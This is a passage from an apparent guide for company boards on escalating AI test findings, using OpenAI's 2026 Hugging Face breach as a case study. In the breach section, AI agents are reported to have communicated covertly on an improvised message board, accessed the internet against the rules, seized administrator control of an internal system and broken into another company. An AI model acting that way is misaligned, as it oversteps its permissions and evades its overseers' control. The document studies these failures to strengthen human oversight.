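| Tester | The agent showed us another customer's record in 2 of 400 attempts. We don't know whether someone could collect records in bulk. |
| Head of testing | The agent has a record-disclosure flaw, rated Medium. We have not tested bulk collection. |
| Head of the product | Testing is complete. One Medium finding is open, and an engineer is working on it. |
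| Chief executive | The service agent is on track for 1 February. |

None of these people lied, but each cut what the next reader didn't seem to need, and the third version no longer mentioned the customers or the gap in the testing.

This can happen even if everyone is fairly careful. If each person who summarises a report has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, it survives three summaries only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

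An approaching launch date makes it harder to pass on bad news. Three days before launch, a flaw that would have been one more task for the engineers three months before means a delay that somebody has to explain to the chief executive, so it becomes tempting to call the flaw minor. The person reporting it may also be in charge of the product. If so, they know a fix is on the way and may honestly consider the problem solved.

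A cheap protection is to copy the tester's first two sentences, unchanged, into every later version. Managers can put their own view underneath.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, some of the company's staff had already seen warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post of 26 August, admits that weaknesses in how the company escalated those signs contributed to the incident. The post and the technical report that OpenAI released the same day allow a rough reconstruction:

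| Date | What staff knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
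| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | Staff took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The leaders of the response had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents' activity, six days after the main break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

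Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. "Failed to act on" is more accurate than "missed", because staff noticed the message board in May and again in June. Eight days after the June alert, the people leading the next response still didn't know what their colleagues had found. They repaired a damaged system, but nobody dealt with the agents' behaviour before the tests restarted.

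The decision on 27 June may have seemed reasonable at the time, because the agents were taking a hacking test and some odd network activity was to be expected. OpenAI adds that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may have left staff unsure who should handle it.

OpenAI's own wording also varied. It wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". A director who read only the technical report would have missed the clearer admission.

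Two employees had raised a related worry months before the breach. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report based partly on their emails to top executives. The employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI later confirmed that it had not been running its monitors of models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the breach. The emails seem to have identified a real gap, though the published extracts don't show how specific the warnings were.

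OpenAI disputes that it ignores warnings. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, reports a reply from company spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also accepted that the company needs to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

The public evidence doesn't show whether any director heard about the May observation, the June alert or the two employees' emails before the breach. OpenAI's technical report describes the board's Safety and Security Committee as providing independent oversight, and says that the repairs and the investigation went through the company's safety governance processes, but both statements describe the period after the breach. OpenAI needs a better route to the board if nobody told the directors, but if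 somebody did, a better route would have made no difference, and the question is why they didn't act.

*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, cites five people who said that employees had raised other security concerns with top leaders and directors in earlier years. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

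Going directly to the board could also be risky. *OpenAI #8*, on the blog thezvi, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who says he got "an official HR warning" for sharing a security memo with the board after a major incident. This is one man's account of a dispute with his employer, but employees who hear such a story will probably hesitate to write to a director, whether or not it is fair.

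### Conditions that oblige staff to tell the board

An *escalation trigger* is a condition, set in advance, under which staff must tell the board about a problem. Employees then don't have to decide whether the problem is serious enough to bother a director with, and managers can't treat the message as disloyal.

OpenAI is introducing triggers for its own staff. It plans to define which kinds of model behaviour require escalation, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it already expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This new rule reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

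OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors during the investigation to catch this sort of behaviour, so they may do less well on other sorts. An alert also achieves little unless someone has a duty to act on it, as the 27 June alert showed.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, OpenAI's new rules are still a promise, because the company has published a description of them but no record of how staff have used them.

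A board needs some triggers of its own, because OpenAI's rules mainly concern the people who handle an incident and regular meetings are too slow. In his foreword to the NACD handbook, Andersen recommends putting cybersecurity on the board's agenda every quarter. A committee that met every 13 weeks would have had about an even chance of meeting in the 46 days between 26 May and the first intrusion at Hugging Face on 11 July, and about a 15% chance of meeting in the 14 days after the June alert.

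A company that runs AI agents could start with triggers like these:

| Condition | Who must hear, and when | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches data or a system that the rules put off limits | The committee's chair, within 24 hours | The agent stays off |
| A test result breaks a limit set by the board | The committee's chair, within two days | Nobody launches the system |
| Managers want to restart a system that either rule has stopped | The committee, before the restart | The system stays off |
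| A manager overrules a tester who advised stopping | The committee's chair, within a week | The manager's written reason stays on file |
| A fix for a serious finding is 30 days late | The whole committee, at its next meeting | The affected function stays restricted |

Staff can observe whether each condition has been met. "A significant safety concern" would be a poor trigger, because a team that wants to launch can decide that a concern isn't significant. The head of testing should be able to contact the chair without anyone's permission.

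Too many triggers would also do harm, because a chair who gets a message every day may not read the important one. Before the board adopts a trigger, staff can count how many times it would have fired in the past year. If it would have fired 200 times, the condition is too broad for the board, though it may still suit a security manager.

As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A precise trigger in a published framework would be easier to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might want to keep it vague. The board can still adopt the precise version as an internal rule.

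### People outside the product team

Triggers work only if someone is willing to report that a condition has been met. That is easier for people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the product. Companies in other industries commonly have a chief risk officer who doesn't run any product, and an internal audit team that checks whether controls work and reports to a board committee.

Stelling and colleagues looked for such arrangements in their December 2025 assessment of 12 AI companies' safety frameworks. Their six groups of governance criteria include decision-making, advisory and challenge functions, audit, and board-level oversight. The median score was 20% for governance as a whole and 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on that last criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven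 of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal audit.

A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 75% for governance. The gap between this figure and the median was wider than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, weak governance is one of the easier problems to fix.

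The scores partly reflect the assessors' judgement, and because they cover only written commitments, a company could have a strong internal audit team and get no credit for it. A company could also get credit for oversight bodies that do little in practice, because they can only challenge a decision if somebody brings it to them. OpenAI had both an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee when its staff saw the agents' message board, yet the leaders of the July response didn't know what it meant.

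Private sessions give directors another way to hear from staff. The committee meets the head of testing or risk without the chief executive or the product's managers, as audit committees commonly do with their auditors. The session should take place at every meeting, even when there is nothing to discuss, because asking for one looks like an accusation if sessions happen only on request.

Directors can use the time to ask what the paper left out, whether anyone asked the testers to change their wording, and what they would do if the decision were theirs. A head of testing who expects to keep working with the product's managers may still hold back, so it helps if the committee has to approve that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. Companies have long used these measures with auditors, and OpenAI's case shows why a company might need them, but neither shows how well they work for AI findings.

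### The dispute over who may speak to outside evaluators

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager.

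OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations of its information-handling policies, which it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not published the details, and it did not link its decision to METR or to the breach.

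The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says that the company's reason was access to an executive's email, that OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter adds that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

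The researchers published the letter on 8 October. Its addressees included the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In the letter, they warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence OpenAI is withholding. A company has good reason to control who shares confidential information, but staff who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less than the evaluator needs, even if every dismissal was justified.

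Clear written rules would reduce the uncertainty. They could list what staff may share freely, name someone who must answer other requests within a day, and require a report to the committee whenever that person refuses one. The committee could also review any plan to dismiss the employee who deals with the evaluator. It would then hear both sides while it could still change the outcome, instead of reading a public letter afterwards.

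### Who pays outside testers, sets their scope and reads the full report

An outside tester faces less pressure from colleagues but may depend on the company for access and future work. It is hard to avoid having the company pay, as it normally does, but the board can change who does the hiring. Since 2002, US law has made the audit committee of a listed company, not its managers, responsible for appointing and overseeing the financial auditor. A board could give a committee the same responsibility for AI testers.

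An outside investigation's scope can matter more than its fee. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reposts METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated mostly on 7 to 13 July, which covers the attack itself. That period excludes the observation in May, the alert in June and the response to the outage on 5–6 July, which a director would probably most want an outsider to examine.

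A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites reporting by The New York Times that the company dictated the terms of the investigation and allowed data on only one week. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Both statements can be true, because a company that sets a narrow scope may have little left to redact.

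Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, sets out rules that would prevent much of this. Janssen designed them for testing the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy, but they would also suit tests of an AI system:

- An independent board committee commissions the work and records its scope in the minutes, and the managers responsible for the project can't narrow it.
- Managers may correct factual errors, but they may not delete or soften a finding.
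- The testers report directly to the committee, and management's response goes in a separate document.
- If the company refuses access to something, the testers report the refusal as a finding.
- The testers have no role in carrying out the project and no financial interest in its going ahead.

Janssen states that nobody has yet validated the design on real boards, and proposes an experiment to test it. Boards would review the same AI strategy with and without the testers' material, and researchers would compare the decisions.

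The testers can send the committee their draft at the same time as they send it to management, so that directors can see every change between the draft and the final report. Directors should also get the full version of the report, including anything the company removes before publication.

The White House accord leaves most of these points open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could meet the commitment by commissioning a thorough examination, or by hiring a firm that helped design its safeguards and asking about only a few of them.

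As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that require accredited assessors. The argument about scope and conflicts is still sound, but a board should be more sceptical about accreditation, which would limit competition and might exclude small research groups with better technical skills. Desai acknowledges that assurance professionals and technical evaluators bring different expertise, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

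### After the decision

After the board votes, four steps can keep the finding from being forgotten again. Directors restate it in their own words, the secretary records the decision, testers check the fixes, and the board's acceptance of any risk expires on a set date. Only the testing step has direct experimental support. The other three are proposals, though they take little effort to try.

**Restating the finding.** Just before the vote, the chair asks a director to say what could go wrong, who would be harmed and what the proposed decision would do about it. The tester then says whether the director is right. At the retailer, a director might say, "There's a medium bug in the lookups, and the engineers are fixing it." The tester could reply that the agent has shown strangers other customers' details, and that the fix won't be ready until May. Doctors use a similar method to check that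 patients have understood them. Restating a finding may embarrass some directors, so the chair should go first and then take turns with the others.

**Recording the decision.** Ordinary minutes often record only that the board approved a proposal. Janssen's decision record also covers the assumptions tested, the quality of the evidence for each, management's response, and the events that would reopen the decision. The retailer's could fit on half a page:

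| Entry | What the secretary writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Launch the service agent on 1 February with customer-record lookups switched off |
| Evidence | Tested: the agent revealed a record in 2 of 400 attempts. Judged: a 5% chance of a bulk leak in a year |
| Not known | Whether one attacker could collect many records; whether new attacks would defeat the refund fix |
| Disagreement | The lead tester would delay the launch until someone has tried new attacks |
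| Condition | Before launch, testers confirm that the agent can't reach the records. The head of customer service is responsible |
| Events that reopen the decision | The agent reveals any customer's record; refund fraud passes $5,000 in a month; the supplier changes the model; the agent gains access to new data or payments |
| Expiry | The board's acceptance of the refund risk ends on 1 May |

The entry for what is not known will be the most useful one a year later. If a bulk leak happens, the record will show that directors knew about the gap and switched lookups off because of it. Under the Delaware standard, directors are at risk if they knowingly ignore a problem. The record is evidence that they didn't, which should reassure directors who worry that a lawyer could use the entry against them.

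The engineers who made a fix shouldn't be the ones who declare that it works. A tester should close the finding, after repeating the old attacks and trying new ones. CAISI's agent-hijacking tests are good evidence that repeating the old attacks is not enough.

The retest also has to be large enough to show whether the flaw remains. The agent revealed a record in 0.5% of attempts. If the fix did nothing and attempts were independent, a retest of 100 attempts would find no leaks 61% of the time (0.995^100), and repeating the original 400 attempts would find none 13% of the time. The retailer would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. Rarer failures need larger retests, so a board should be wary of a fix that passed a smaller test than the one that found the flaw.

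Later changes can undo a fix. Desai describes a joint scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. A fixed schedule is easy to audit, but the retailer should also retest whenever its supplier changes the model.

**Letting accepted risks expire.** A board accepts a risk based on the evidence it has that day, but attackers then get better tools and managers give the agent new powers. Without an end date, an acceptance that made sense for a small trial can still be in force when the agent serves every customer.

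The record therefore needs a date and a default that applies if nobody acts by then. The default should be the safer option, because otherwise a busy committee can extend the risk just by leaving it off the agenda. At the retailer, if testers have not tried new attacks on the refund fix by 1 May, the agent can no longer issue refunds without staff approval from that day. Managers who want to restore that ability have to bring the board new test results.
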